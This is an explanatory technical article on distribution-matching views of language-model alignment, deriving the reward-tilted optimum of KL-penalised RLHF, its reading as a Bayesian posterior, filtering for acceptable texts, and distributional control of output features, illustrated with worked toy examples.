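# Distribution-Matching Alignment of Language Models and the Reward-Tilted Posterior

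## How a reward reshapes a language model's distribution

In distribution matching, a designer specifies a target probability distribution over texts, then fine-tunes a language model to generate texts with those probabilities or draws samples that approximate them. The approach overlaps with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. In RLHF, a model generates text, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. With that penalty, the best solution is known to be the original model's distribution reweighted by the exponentiated reward. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, treats alignment as conditioning, in which a predictor updates on evidence about what people prefer. How far this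 view holds depends on what the reweighted distribution is and how close real training comes to it.

### Texts, rewards and divergence

An autoregressive language model, the standard kind, generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the probability of the whole text, so the model defines a distribution over complete texts. The mathematics below uses this distribution. Here π_ref(x) is the probability that the reference model, the model before tuning, gives to text x, and π_θ(x) is the probability under the model being tuned, which has weights θ. If there is a prompt, every probability is conditional on it and the argument is otherwise the same.

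A reward function r gives each complete text a number. The number may come from a second model trained on human comparisons, or from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right. A toy world with only four possible texts is enough to see what a reward does:

| Text | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 |

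The reference model mostly generates the text with the worst score and seldom generates the best one.

Comparing two distributions requires a measure of difference, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log[q(x)/p(x)]

The sum runs over all texts and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. Because the average uses q's probabilities, swapping q and p changes the value. With p as the target, reverse KL is KL(π_θ‖p), which is large when the model produces texts that are unlikely under the target. Forward KL is KL(p‖π_θ), which is large when the model gives too little probability to texts that are likely under the target. If the model can't match the target exactly, minimizing reverse KL and minimizing forward KL can produce quite different models.

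### What happens with reward alone

The simplest plan is to maximise the expected reward, E[r] = Σ π(x) r(x). In the toy world, the reference model's expected reward is 0.75. Moving one percentage point of probability from C to D raises it by 0.01, and moving one from A to D raises it by 0.03. The maximum is 3, reached only when D has probability 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that a better reward function would not prevent it. Even if D really is the best text and training explores every text perfectly, the optimal model still produces only D. In practice, the model's output becomes repetitive and less fluent and varied, which earlier researchers had seen in translation, summarisation and dialogue.

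If C and D tied with a score of 3, then always producing C, always producing D and every mixture of the two would have the same expected reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that such ties are normal when a checker marks answers only as right or wrong, and that infinitely many distributions are then optimal.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

The standard remedy subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference model:

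J(π) = E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The positive coefficient β sets how strongly J penalizes divergence from the reference model. In the toy world with β = 1, leaving the reference model unchanged gives J = 0.75, since the average reward is 0.75 and the penalty is zero. Always generating D gives a reward of 3 but a penalty of log(1/0.05), or about 2.996, so J is only about 0.004, and full collapse is now worse than leaving the model unchanged. Neither distribution maximizes J, but the one that does can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

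First write both terms as one sum over texts and take out a factor of −β:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) { log[π(x)/π_ref(x)] − r(x)/β }

Since r(x)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(x)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log[ π(x) / (π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β)) ]

The denominator is a positive weight for each text. Call it P(x) = π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β). These weights do not add up to 1, so P is not yet a distribution. Let Z be their sum over all texts, a quantity known as the partition function, and let p(x) = P(x)/Z. Replacing the denominator by Z p(x) and separating out the constant gives

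J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖p)

The term β log Z does not depend on π, so training can change only the second term. KL is never negative, so J reaches its maximum of β log Z only at π = p. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore equivalent to minimising reverse KL to p. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) published this proof in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* and used it to classify penalised reinforcement learning as a form of distribution matching. The equivalence also holds within a restricted family of models, such as the settings of one neural network's weights, so the member with the highest J also has the lowest reverse KL to p.

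The KL penalty in J is easy to confuse with the KL divergence in the identity. The penalty measures distance from the reference model, where training starts, while the divergence in the identity measures distance from p.

The distribution p is the tilted distribution, so called because the reward tilts the reference probabilities towards high-scoring texts. Under suitable assumptions it is also a Bayesian posterior. For the four texts with β = 1, the weights are 0.50 × 1, 0.30 × 2.718, 0.15 × 7.389 and 0.05 × 20.086:

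| Text | Weight P | Tilted probability p |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.146 |
| B | 0.815 | 0.238 |
| C | 1.108 | 0.323 |
| D | 1.004 | 0.293 |
| Sum | Z ≈ 3.43 | 1 |

D's probability has risen nearly sixfold, but C remains slightly ahead because the reference model makes C three times as likely as D, and D's one extra point of reward multiplies its weight by only 2.718. The maximum of J is log 3.43, about 1.232. The reference model's J is 0.482 lower, which equals KL(π_ref‖p), as the identity implies. The reverse divergence, KL(p‖π_ref), is 0.531.

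### What the coefficient controls

The rewards affect p only through their differences. Adding 10 to every score scales Z but leaves each probability unchanged. Doubling every score, however, has the same effect on p as halving β. The table below gives the optimum for the toy world at five values of β, with the expected reward and the divergence from the reference model.

| β | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | KL(p‖π_ref) |
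|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.462 | 0.306 | 0.169 | 0.062 | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.304 | 0.251 | 0.138 | 1.22 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 1.76 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.264 | 0.649 | 2.55 | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | >0.999 | 3.00 | 2.99 |

A large β gives a distribution close to the reference model. As β shrinks towards zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring text that the reference model can produce. A text with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability at any β, however high its reward. Between these extremes, each row shows the highest average reward possible at that distance from the reference model. For example, no distribution within 0.53 of the reference model has an average reward above 1.76. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes this trade-off curve as the target of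 many reinforcement-learning methods.

Dividing one tilted probability by another cancels Z, which makes pairs of texts simple to compare:

log[p(x₁)/p(x₂)] = log[π_ref(x₁)/π_ref(x₂)] + [r(x₁) − r(x₂)]/β

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build their analysis on this ratio. It gives the value of β at which two texts are equally probable. For C and D that value is 1/log 3, about 0.91, so C is more probable above it and D is more probable below it. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 between two texts that start out equally likely becomes a probability ratio above 10⁴³. A model that collapses at such a setting may simply have reached the optimum of its objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure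 to collapse to the expected-reward term, which the KL penalty only counteracts. The table is consistent with this explanation, since the penalty keeps all four texts at non-negligible probability when β = 1 but has almost no effect when β = 0.1.

### Keeping only the acceptable texts

Some requirements are all or nothing. For example, a proof must be valid, and a designer may want a chatbot never to swear. Let b(x) be 1 for acceptable texts and 0 for the rest. The filtered distribution has weights π_ref(x) b(x), again divided by their sum, Z. If only C and D are acceptable, the weights are 0, 0, 0.15 and 0.05, so Z is 0.20 and the filtered probabilities are 0.75 for C and 0.25 for D. Here Z is the share of the reference model's texts that are acceptable.

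After filtering, C is still three times as likely as D, because filtering removes unacceptable texts without changing the relative probabilities of the rest. Among distributions that produce only acceptable texts, the filtered one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. In the toy world that divergence is log 5, about 1.61, compared with 1.90 for always generating C and 3.00 for always generating D.

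If the reward is b itself, so that C and D earn 1 and the other texts earn 0, the tilted distribution approaches the filtered one as β approaches zero. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) prove this limit in general in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. At β = 1, the acceptable texts have a combined probability of only 0.40, and reaching 0.90 requires lowering β to about 0.28. As β approaches zero, these pass-or-fail scores keep C and D in their original proportions, whereas graded scores leave only D. Dymetman warns that the β needed for 90% validity depends on how often the reference model's texts pass. It is about 0.23 if they pass 10% of the time and 0.45 if they pass half the time, so the same β can produce different validity rates in different models.

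When β is exactly 0, there is no penalty and therefore no reason to prefer the filtered distribution. Kruszewski and colleagues note that some researchers do train with β = 0 on checkable tasks. The filtered distribution also cannot replace p in the reverse-KL identity. It assigns zero probability to A and B, so any model that gives either one a probability above zero has infinite reverse KL to it. Forward KL is finite as long as the model can produce both C and D.

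### A target that is easy to score and hard to sample

For real models, we can compute the tilted distribution's we
ight P(x) for any finished text, but not the normalizing constant Z. Computing P(x) only requires running the reference model to get the text's probability, running the reward function, and multiplying. Z is a sum over every possible text, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of length 100. A distribution specified by such weights is called an energy-based model, a term borrowed from physics, where low energy means high probability. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) contrasts these models with autoregressive ones, whose probabilities already add up to 1 because the probabilities at each step do.

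Z can still be estimated by averaging exp(r(x)/β) over texts sampled from the reference model, but the estimate gets worse as β falls. At β = 0.1, text D accounts for more than 99.9% of Z and appears in only one sample in twenty. In a realistic space of texts, the ones that contribute most to Z may never be sampled.

Sampling from p would be hard even if Z were known exactly. Suppose A and D begin with one word, and B and C begin with another. The reference model chooses the word that begins A and D with probability 0.55. Under the tilted distribution at β = 1, that probability is 0.146 + 0.293, or about 0.44, and computing it requires summing the weights of all complete texts that start with that word. Every later token requires a similar sum over possible endings. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove that when the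 reward is the model's own log-probability, adjusting each next-token choice locally does not in general reproduce the distribution over whole texts.

This difficulty helps explain why reverse KL is the usual training objective. It averages over texts from the model being tuned, which are easy to generate. Forward KL averages over texts from p, so a method that minimises it has to reweight samples from another distribution.

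Korbak, Perez and Buckley usefully separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it, two tasks that ordinary reinforcement learning combines. Choosing the target includes setting the reward and β and deciding whether to tilt or filter. Either task can go wrong without the other. For example, a tuned model that nearly always generates D has matched its target well if β was 0.1 but has missed it badly if β was 1. More training could help in the second case, but in the first the designer would have to change the target.

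The approximation can fail because of how the KL penalty is implemented. The penalty is a sum over all texts, so training code estimates it from samples. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examined where the code puts this estimate. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, adds it directly to the training loss, so the gradient differs from that of the true penalty. Their runs with this arrangement were stable but did not optimise J, so the exact identity between J and reverse KL does not apply to them.

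A designer can also approximate the target distribution without training the reference model, by changing how texts are sampled from it. The simplest method is to discard each unacceptable text and generate another.

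## When the tilted distribution is a Bayesian posterior

Someone who discards every unacceptable text and keeps the rest is conditioning the model's distribution on acceptability, in the ordinary statistical sense. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does something similar with a graded reward. On this account the reference model is a prior, the reward supplies evidence, and the tuned model approximates the posterior, which is the distribution that results from updating the prior on the evidence. This conditioning view rests on three premises:

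1. The distribution that maximises the penalised reward is a Bayesian posterior whose prior is the reference model.
2. Training brings the model close to that distribution.
3. The tuned model therefore keeps the properties of a predictor that has updated on evidence.

Premise 1 comes first because algebra nearly settles it. For any event E, Bayes' rule gives

p(x | E) = π_ref(x) p(E | x) / p(E)

Here p(E | x), the likelihood, is the probability of the event given text x, and p(E) is the average likelihood over the reference model's texts. The tilted distribution has the same form, with exp(r(x)/β) in place of the likelihood and Z in place of p(E).

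Calling the optimum a posterior rules out almost nothing until someone specifies the event, because any distribution q over the four texts of the toy world can be a posterior. If the likelihood is proportional to q(x)/π_ref(x), Bayes' rule returns q. For example, the distribution that gives each text a probability of 0.25 is the posterior for an event with likelihoods 0.10, 0.17, 0.33 and 1.

### Filters

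Suppose a dialogue system must never produce a curse word. Let b(x) be 0 if x contains a curse and 1 otherwise, as Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) do in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*. (Korbak, Perez and Buckley use the same example but print the two values reversed.) The event "x contains no curse" has likelihood b(x) and prior probability Z, and conditioning on it by Bayes' rule gives the filtered distribution. Anyone can check whether the event occurred by reading the text. In the toy world, filtering correctly leaves the ratio of C to D unchanged, because both were certain to pass.

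Kruszewski and colleagues apply this to mathematics, with b supplied by Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Their target keeps every correct proof that the original model could write, which matters when the only proofs of a hard theorem are ones the model rarely writes. The target is conditioned on the checker accepting the text. For Lean, that is very close to the proof being correct, but a list of banned words also lets through texts with misspelled curses. Filtering multiplies the probability of those texts by 1/Z, as it does for every other text that passes. A filter also checks each text separately, so a requirement on the output as a whole, such as that half of all biographies be about women, needs a different construction.

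A pass-or-fail reward with a positive β acts as unreliable evidence that a text is acceptable. Before normalization, the tilt multiplies the probability of each acceptable text by e^(1/β) and the others by 1. Dividing both factors by e^(1/β) gives likelihoods of 1 and e^(−1/β), which describe a checker that approves every acceptable text and wrongly approves a fraction e^(−1/β) of the rest. At β = 1 that fraction is 0.37, which is why C and D have a total probability of only 0.40. The designer's choice of β sets this error rate, even if the actual checker makes no mistakes.

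### An event for graded rewards

For a graded reward, the Bayesian reading needs an event that becomes more probable as the score rises. Korbak and colleagues take theirs from control as inference, a framework that treats choosing actions as probabilistic inference. Levine (2018) gives the standard account in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* and credits the idea to earlier work on KL control and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. He attaches a binary "optimality variable" O to each step, sets the probability that O = 1 to exp(r), where r is the reward, and then infers the actions by assuming that every step was optimal. Levine concedes that setting the probability this way may look like a "peculiar and arbitrary choice", but defends it because it produces a posterior in which high-reward courses of action are exponentially more probable.

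For language models, a whole text takes the place of the sequence of actions. Korbak notes that most maximum-entropy methods start from a uniform prior and keep revising their target during training. Here the prior is a trained language model and the target stays fixed, so there is a single posterior.

The derivation starts from the probability of the event under the prior. With β folded into the reward, p(O=1 | x) = exp(r(x)/β), so

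log p(O=1) = log Σ π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β)

Multiplying and dividing each term by π_θ(x) turns the sum into an average over the tuned model's texts:

log p(O=1) = log Σ π_θ(x) [ π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / π_θ(x) ]

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Therefore

log p(O=1) ≥ Σ π_θ(x) log[ π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / π_θ(x) ] = E[r]/β − KL(π_θ‖π_ref)

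The right-hand side is the penalised objective J divided by β. Statisticians call such a bound an evidence lower bound, and variational inference approximates a posterior by maximising it. By the reverse-KL identity, the gap between the two sides is KL(π_θ‖p).

In this derivation, the penalty follows from seeking a posterior with π_ref as its prior, rather than being added to prevent collapse. Korbak, Perez and Buckley regard this as the main insight of the Bayesian picture. The derivation explains the penalty's form but assumes the likelihood exp(r/β) without independent justification.

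A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so the derivation needs rewards that are never positive. Levine points out that this condition is mild, because one can subtract the maximum from any reward that has an upper bound. In the toy world the rewards become −3, −2, −1 and 0, and at β = 1 the likelihoods are 0.050, 0.135, 0.368 and 1. The posterior is still the tilted distribution, and the event has a prior probability of 0.171. Subtracting 5 instead of 3 gives the same posterior but lowers the event's probability to 0.023, so how surprising the evidence is depends on an arbitrary constant.

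If the reward has no upper bound, there may be no such event. For example, a model might write texts of n tokens with probability 1/2ⁿ and receive a reward of 0.5 per token. At β = 1 the weights have a finite sum, so the tilted distribution exists, but no positive constant can scale exp(0.5n) to 1 or below for every n. Real systems cap the length of a text, so there are finitely many texts and the reward has a maximum. The condition therefore holds in practice.

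Levine also shows that one can delete O, put exp(r) into the model directly as an unnormalised weight, and reach the same conclusions. This change of notation is harmless for planning a robot's movements but awkward for the conditioning view, because that view depends on the reward being evidence of something, and the mathematics works equally well if it isn't.

Probability theory allows updating on evidence without a described observation, which is called virtual evidence. For example, a doctor might learn only that a laboratory result is five times as likely in people with a disease as in people without it. The doctor can then raise a 10% prior probability of disease to about 36% without knowing what the test was. This update is right only if some real test has that ratio. A reward function gives ratios in the same form, exp([r(x₁) − r(x₂)]/β), but they usually do not come from a test.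 Anyone who accepts the ratios should accept the tilted distribution, but whether to accept them depends on where the reward came from.

O = 1 has a clear meaning in one example in the 2022 paper. If r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that x is inoffensive, and β = 1, then exp(r(x)) is that probability and O = 1 means that the text is inoffensive. Elsewhere the paper defines O = 1 to mean that the language model is optimal, which fits badly with a likelihood that depends on a single text. Korbak's thesis rewords the evidence as the assumption that the model is optimal at trading off reward against fit to the prior, which, taken literally, makes the prior part of the evidence used to update it.

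### What the choice of β means

Go and colleagues tested a reward of this kind. Their reward was log φ(x), where φ(x) was a classifier's probability that a text had positive sentiment, and their reference model was GPT-2 small. They set β to 0.1, which makes exp(log φ(x)/β) equal to φ(x)¹⁰. Their target was therefore proportional to π_ref(x) φ(x)¹⁰, rather than the π_ref(x) φ(x) that conditioning on positive sentiment would give.

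Bayes' rule would give the tenth power if ten judges, independent of one another given the text, all called it positive. One positive judgment multiplies the odds of a text with φ = 0.9 relative to a text with φ = 0.5 by 1.8, and ten multiply them by about 357. But there was only one classifier, and consulting it again would reveal nothing new, so a β of 0.1 counts the same evidence ten times. A β above 1 discounts the evidence, which is sensible when one only partly trusts the classifier.

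Someone updating on a real observation can't choose β freely, because the strength of the evidence depends on how the observation came about. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) explicitly defines its goal as a posterior given that the response is good, but it too raises the likelihood to an adjustable power. Scaling the rewards has the same effect as changing β, so strong evidence and scaled-up weak evidence can produce the same tilted distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that their perspective offers little guidance on choosing hyperparameters. At β = 0.001, a log-probability reward would count a thousand times, and the result would still be a posterior, but one that treats the evidence as far stronger than one classifier could justify.

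### What human comparisons are evidence of

In RLHF, the reward usually comes from people who see two answers and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, under which x₁ beats x₂ with probability exp(r(x₁)) / [exp(r(x₁)) + exp(r(x₂))]. According to Go and colleagues, this formula fits a person who chooses among several samples with probability proportional to a private score φ, and the best-fitting reward is then log φ.

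So exp(r) equals φ again, but this φ need not be the probability of anything. Doubling it for every text would leave all the person's choices unchanged, so comparisons determine only the ratios between values of φ. It is also unclear whose φ this is, since a single reward function has to represent annotators who often disagree. Korbak, Perez and Buckley cite two well-known RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

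The chooser does suggest an event, however. Suppose the reference model writes a large pool of texts and the person selects one. A text's chance of selection is its φ divided by the pool's total. In a large pool, the total hardly depends on any one text, so the chance is almost proportional to φ and the selected text approximately follows the tilted distribution with β = 1. The proportionality fails in a pool of two, which is closer to what annotators see, because each text's φ is a large part of the total.

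Wang and colleagues propose an event closer to the data, in which a response is good if the person would prefer it to a fixed reference answer. Under Bradley–Terry, the likelihood is σ(r(x) − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Unlike exp(r), this likelihood levels off at 1. The table applies each of these events to the toy world with the same rewards.

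| Text | Reference model | Picked from a pair | Preferred to an answer scoring 2 | Tilted, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.351 | 0.237 | 0.146 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.337 | 0.320 | 0.238 |
| C | 0.150 | 0.224 | 0.298 | 0.323 |
| D | 0.050 | 0.088 | 0.145 | 0.293 |

D's probability ranges from 9% to 29%, depending on what we assume the comparisons showed. Raising the reference answer's score moves the fourth column towards the fifth, and at a score of 10 the two columns agree to within 0.001. Using the raw reward at β = 1 is therefore like learning that a text beat a rival far better than anything the model writes, which is a comparison no annotator made.

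The difference matters most among answers that are already good. If two responses would beat the reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time, tilting by the raw reward raises the probability of the second relative to the first by a factor of about ten, while the likelihood that Wang and colleagues use raises it by a factor of only 1.01. They doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell such responses apart.

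Their event also gives a rule for combining goals. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent given the prompt and response, summing log σ(r − r_ref) over the two goals conditions on the response being good in both respects. A response that wins 90% of the time on each quality has the same total raw reward as one that wins 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other, but the transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

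Wang and colleagues tested this on a small PaLM 2 model. They used a stock refusal as the reference for harmlessness and the 85th-percentile score among 64 sampled answers as the reference for helpfulness. At every level of divergence from the starting model, the transformed rewards gave better combined results on the two qualities than the raw sums did. Training on the raw sums usually improved one quality while worsening the other, and the results got worse when the model moved far from its starting point. Specifying the event therefore has practical value, which developers miss when they use a raw reward and call the result conditioning on human preferences.

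### When the outcome depends on chance

So far the reward has been fixed. Now suppose an agent can choose between a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 3 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The gamble's average reward is 0.3, so the safe action is better. The prior gives each action a probability of 0.5, and β is 1.

Conditioning applies to trajectories, each made up of an action and its outcome. As before, the weight is the prior probability multiplied by exp(r):

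| Trajectory | Prior | Weight | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action, pays 1 | 0.50 | 1.359 | 0.483 |
| Gamble, pays 3 | 0.05 | 1.004 | 0.357 |
| Gamble, pays 0 | 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.160 |

The gamble has a total posterior probability of about 52%, and it wins in 69% of those cases. This is sound as a guess about the past, since evidence that things went well is evidence that a gamble paid off. But it fails as a plan because the agent controls only whether to gamble, not the outcome.

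Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty changes only the action probabilities and leaves the probability of winning the gamble at 0.1. It averages the reward for each action before exponentiating, so the weights are 0.5 × e¹ for the safe action and 0.5 × e^0.3 for the gamble. The resulting policy gambles about 33% of the time and earns 0.77 on average. Gambling 52% of the time, as the conditioned agent does, would earn 0.64, slightly less than the 0.65 from choosing between the two actions with equal probability. When β is lowered to 0.5, the conditioned agent gambles 85% of the time and the penalised agent 20%. As β approaches zero, the probability of gambling approaches 1 for the conditioned agent and 0 for the penalised one.

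Levine attributes this risk-seeking behaviour to the posterior's changed odds, which amount to assuming that the agent has some control over its luck. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) also stresses that Levine's framing infers the agent's future observations along with its actions. Levine corrects the problem by holding the environment's probabilities at their true values and letting only the policy vary. This restores the usual penalised objective and still counts as variational inference, but no policy can now match the posterior. In the gamble, even the best policy has a reverse KL of 0.32 from it.

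Single-turn text generation avoids the problem because the text is complete once the model has produced its tokens, and a fixed reward function always gives the same text the same score. Premise 1 therefore holds exactly, whatever event the reward represents. The identity fails if chance affects the outcome after the model has acted. When scores come from inconsistent human raters, penalised training responds to a text's average score, while conditioning on the trajectory would favour texts that divide opinion. In a long conversation, the model doesn't control the user's replies, but conditioning on a good final rating would make easily pleased users more probable.

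Agents that use tools face the same difficulty. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) apply the posterior view to agents built on proprietary models that outsiders cannot retrain. Their method runs 15 copies of the agent in parallel, dropping unpromising runs along the way and duplicating promising ones, so that the surviving runs approximate the posterior over trajectories. To equate this posterior with the optimum of reinforcement learning, they treat the environment's behaviour as part of the policy. They acknowledge that tool outcomes may be random. In that case, the posterior matches the optimum only if the agent can control those outcomes.

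In a simulator, it effectively can, by keeping the run in which the gamble succeeded and discarding the others. It cannot do so after a real purchase or a sent email. The method as implemented is also less optimistic than its formula. Under the formula, a state's value is the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward, which would be 1.07 for the gamble. Hwang and colleagues instead train their value function to predict the average future reward, which is 0.3. Their main results score the best of the 15 finished runs, so they don't show how the method would perform if the agent had only one attempt and could not discard the outcome.

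## Generation with distributional control

A designer can't use a filter to express a goal for a model's output as a whole, such as a balance between men and women in its biographies. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) started with a GPT-2 model that had extra training on Wikipedia biographies. Women were the subject of 7.4% of the biographies it generated, and the goal was 50%. In their method, generation with distributional control, the designer states goals as averages. The method then derives a target distribution from those goals and trains a model towards it.

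The designer first chooses features. A feature φ(x) gives each text x a number, such as 1 if x is a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call the feature's average over a distribution a moment, and a moment constraint sets that average to a chosen value μ. For a yes-or-no feature, μ is the share of texts that have it. Khalifa and colleagues call the constraint pointwise when μ is 1, which requires the feature in every text, and distributional when μ is a share such as 50%. A designer can combine the two, for example by requiring that all the biographies be about scientists and half be about women.

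### The closest distribution that meets the goal

Many distributions can satisfy the same constraints. For example, a model could make 50% of its biographies about women by repeating one biography of a woman and one of a man. Khalifa and colleagues therefore choose the distribution that satisfies the constraints with the smallest KL(p‖π_ref). This generalises the principle of maximum entropy, proposed by the physicist E. T. Jaynes in 1957, which selects the permitted distribution closest to uniform. Here a language model replaces the uniform distribution, so the target keeps that model's fluency.

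For k features, the solution has the weights

P(x) = π_ref(x) exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λₖφₖ(x))

and p(x) = P(x)/Z as before. The numbers λ take whatever values make the constraints hold. This is a tilted distribution in which the weighted features replace r(x)/β.

Khalifa and colleagues take the supporting theorem from Imre Csiszár and Paul Shields, who work in information theory. If any distribution meets the constraints, exactly one of them is closest to the reference model. It has the exponential form above, or is a limit of distributions with that form. Every other distribution c that meets the constraints also satisfies

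KL(c‖π_ref) = KL(c‖p) + KL(p‖π_ref)

This is known as the Pythagorean identity, because KL behaves here like squared distance in a right triangle with its right angle at p.

The proof is short when there is one feature and λ is finite. From the formula for p, log[p(x)/π_ref(x)] equals λφ(x) − log Z. The average of this quantity is λμ − log Z under every distribution whose moment is μ, whichever texts that distribution favours. Splitting log[c/π_ref] into log[c/p] + log[p/π_ref] and averaging over c gives

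KL(c‖π_ref) = KL(c‖p) + λμ − log Z

Setting c = p shows that λμ − log Z is KL(p‖π_ref), and the identity follows. Since KL(c‖p) is positive unless c = p, every other permitted distribution is farther from the reference model than p.

Suppose a designer wants C or D to appear half the time in the toy world of four texts. Together they have a reference probability of 0.20, so λ is log 4, and the target p gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.3125, 0.1875, 0.375 and 0.125. The divergence of p from the reference model is 0.223. Generating only A and D, each half the time, also meets the constraint, but that distribution's divergence from the reference model is 1.151. By the identity, this equals 0.223 plus the distribution's divergence of 0.928 from p.

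A pointwise constraint is the limiting case. No finite λ can remove every unacceptable text, so the full theorem includes a factor that gives zero probability to any text that no permitted distribution could produce. The remaining texts all have φ(x) = 1, so the exponential cancels and leaves the filtered distribution. A large λ approximates this distribution. For the biography model, λ = 7.1 would make 99% of biographies about women.

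### Finding λ

For one yes-or-no feature, λ has a formula. The target multiplies the weight of every biography of a woman by e^λ and leaves the others alone, so equal shares require 0.074 e^λ = 0.926. This gives e^λ of about 12.5 and λ = ln(0.926/0.074), or about 2.53. After dividing by Z, which is 1.852, each biography of a woman is 6.76 times as likely as before, and each of the others is 0.54 times as likely.

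Several overlapping features generally have no such formula, because raising one share also changes the others. Khalifa and colleagues instead draw N texts from the reference model and give each text x_j the weight

w_j = exp(λ₁φ₁(x_j) + … + λₖφₖ(x_j))

Self-normalised importance sampling estimates each moment under the target as Σ w_j φ(x_j) / Σ w_j. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes the need to know Z. The same N texts are used for every λ, so gradient descent can adjust λ until the estimates match the goals.

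If 74 of 1,000 sampled biographies are about women, the estimated share under the target is 18% at λ = 1, 37% at λ = 2 and 50% at λ = 2.53. The λ that gives an estimate of 50% depends on the sample. A sample with only 60 women would give λ = 2.75, and the actual share of women under the resulting target would be 56%. For a feature that occurs once in 10,000 texts, a sample of 1,000 would usually contain no examples, and the estimate would then be zero for every λ.

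Khalifa and colleagues stopped adjusting λ once the squared error of the estimates fell below 0.01. With a single feature, that allows an error of up to ten percentage points, so their target for the biographies could have contained as few as 40% women before training began.

### Updating on uncertain evidence

Because the target multiplies the probability of every biography of a woman by the same factor, it preserves their relative probabilities. If the reference model wrote about one woman twice as often as another, so does the target, and the same holds among the other biographies. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed an update with this property for evidence that falls short of certainty, such as something half seen or half remembered. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, Jeffrey's rule for a hypothesis H and an uncertain proposition E is

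P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) P_new(E) + P_old(H | not E) P_new(not E)

Let H be "the text is x" and E be "the text is about a woman". With P_new(E) = 0.5, the rule gives exactly the target p(x). With P_new(E) = 1, it reduces to ordinary conditioning and gives the filtered distribution. Moment constraints thus extend the conditioning view from evidence that makes an event certain to evidence that only changes its probability.

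Jeffrey's rule does not cover constraints on the average of a graded feature, but philosophers have studied these too. *Deceptive Updating and Minimal Information Methods* (Gaifman, 2012) describes minimising information as the most widely considered way to update under such constraints, and Khalifa and colleagues use this approach. Jaynes originally proposed his principle for selecting a prior, and later authors turned it into a rule for revising one.

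Preserving proportions within each group has side effects. Suppose 20% of the reference model's biographies of men and 5% of its biographies of women are about athletes. Balancing the sexes would then lower the overall share of athletes from about 19% to 12.5%, even though the constraint doesn't mention athletes. The share of athletes among the women would stay at 5%. If the model writes about women in stereotyped ways, increasing the share of biographies about women makes those stereotypes more common in its output.

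According to the encyclopedia entry, Jeffrey's rule is hard to apply in practice because its user must specify the complete direct effect of an observation, and it is doubtful that anyone has ever done so. A designer avoids this difficulty by choosing the new probability, but the chosen 50% is then not evidence about biographies, even though the target has the form of a belief update. If 7.4% were an accurate estimate for biographies on Wikipedia, moving to 50% would make the model a worse predictor of Wikipedia.

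### Why the reward can't be set in advance

Korbak and colleagues argue that reward maximisation can't express a goal such as gender balance, because a reward applies to a single text. This is clearly true without a KL penalty, since any positive bonus for biographies of women makes it optimal to generate only those, and a bonus of zero makes every proportion equally good.

With the penalty, however, a reward of 1 for each biography of a woman has the balanced target as its exact optimum when β = 1/2.53, or about 0.40. To set β, the designer must already know the 2.53, which depends on how often the reference model writes about women (7.4% of the time). If the reference model wrote about women 20% of the time, the same reward and β would produce 76% women. If it were already balanced, they would produce 93%.

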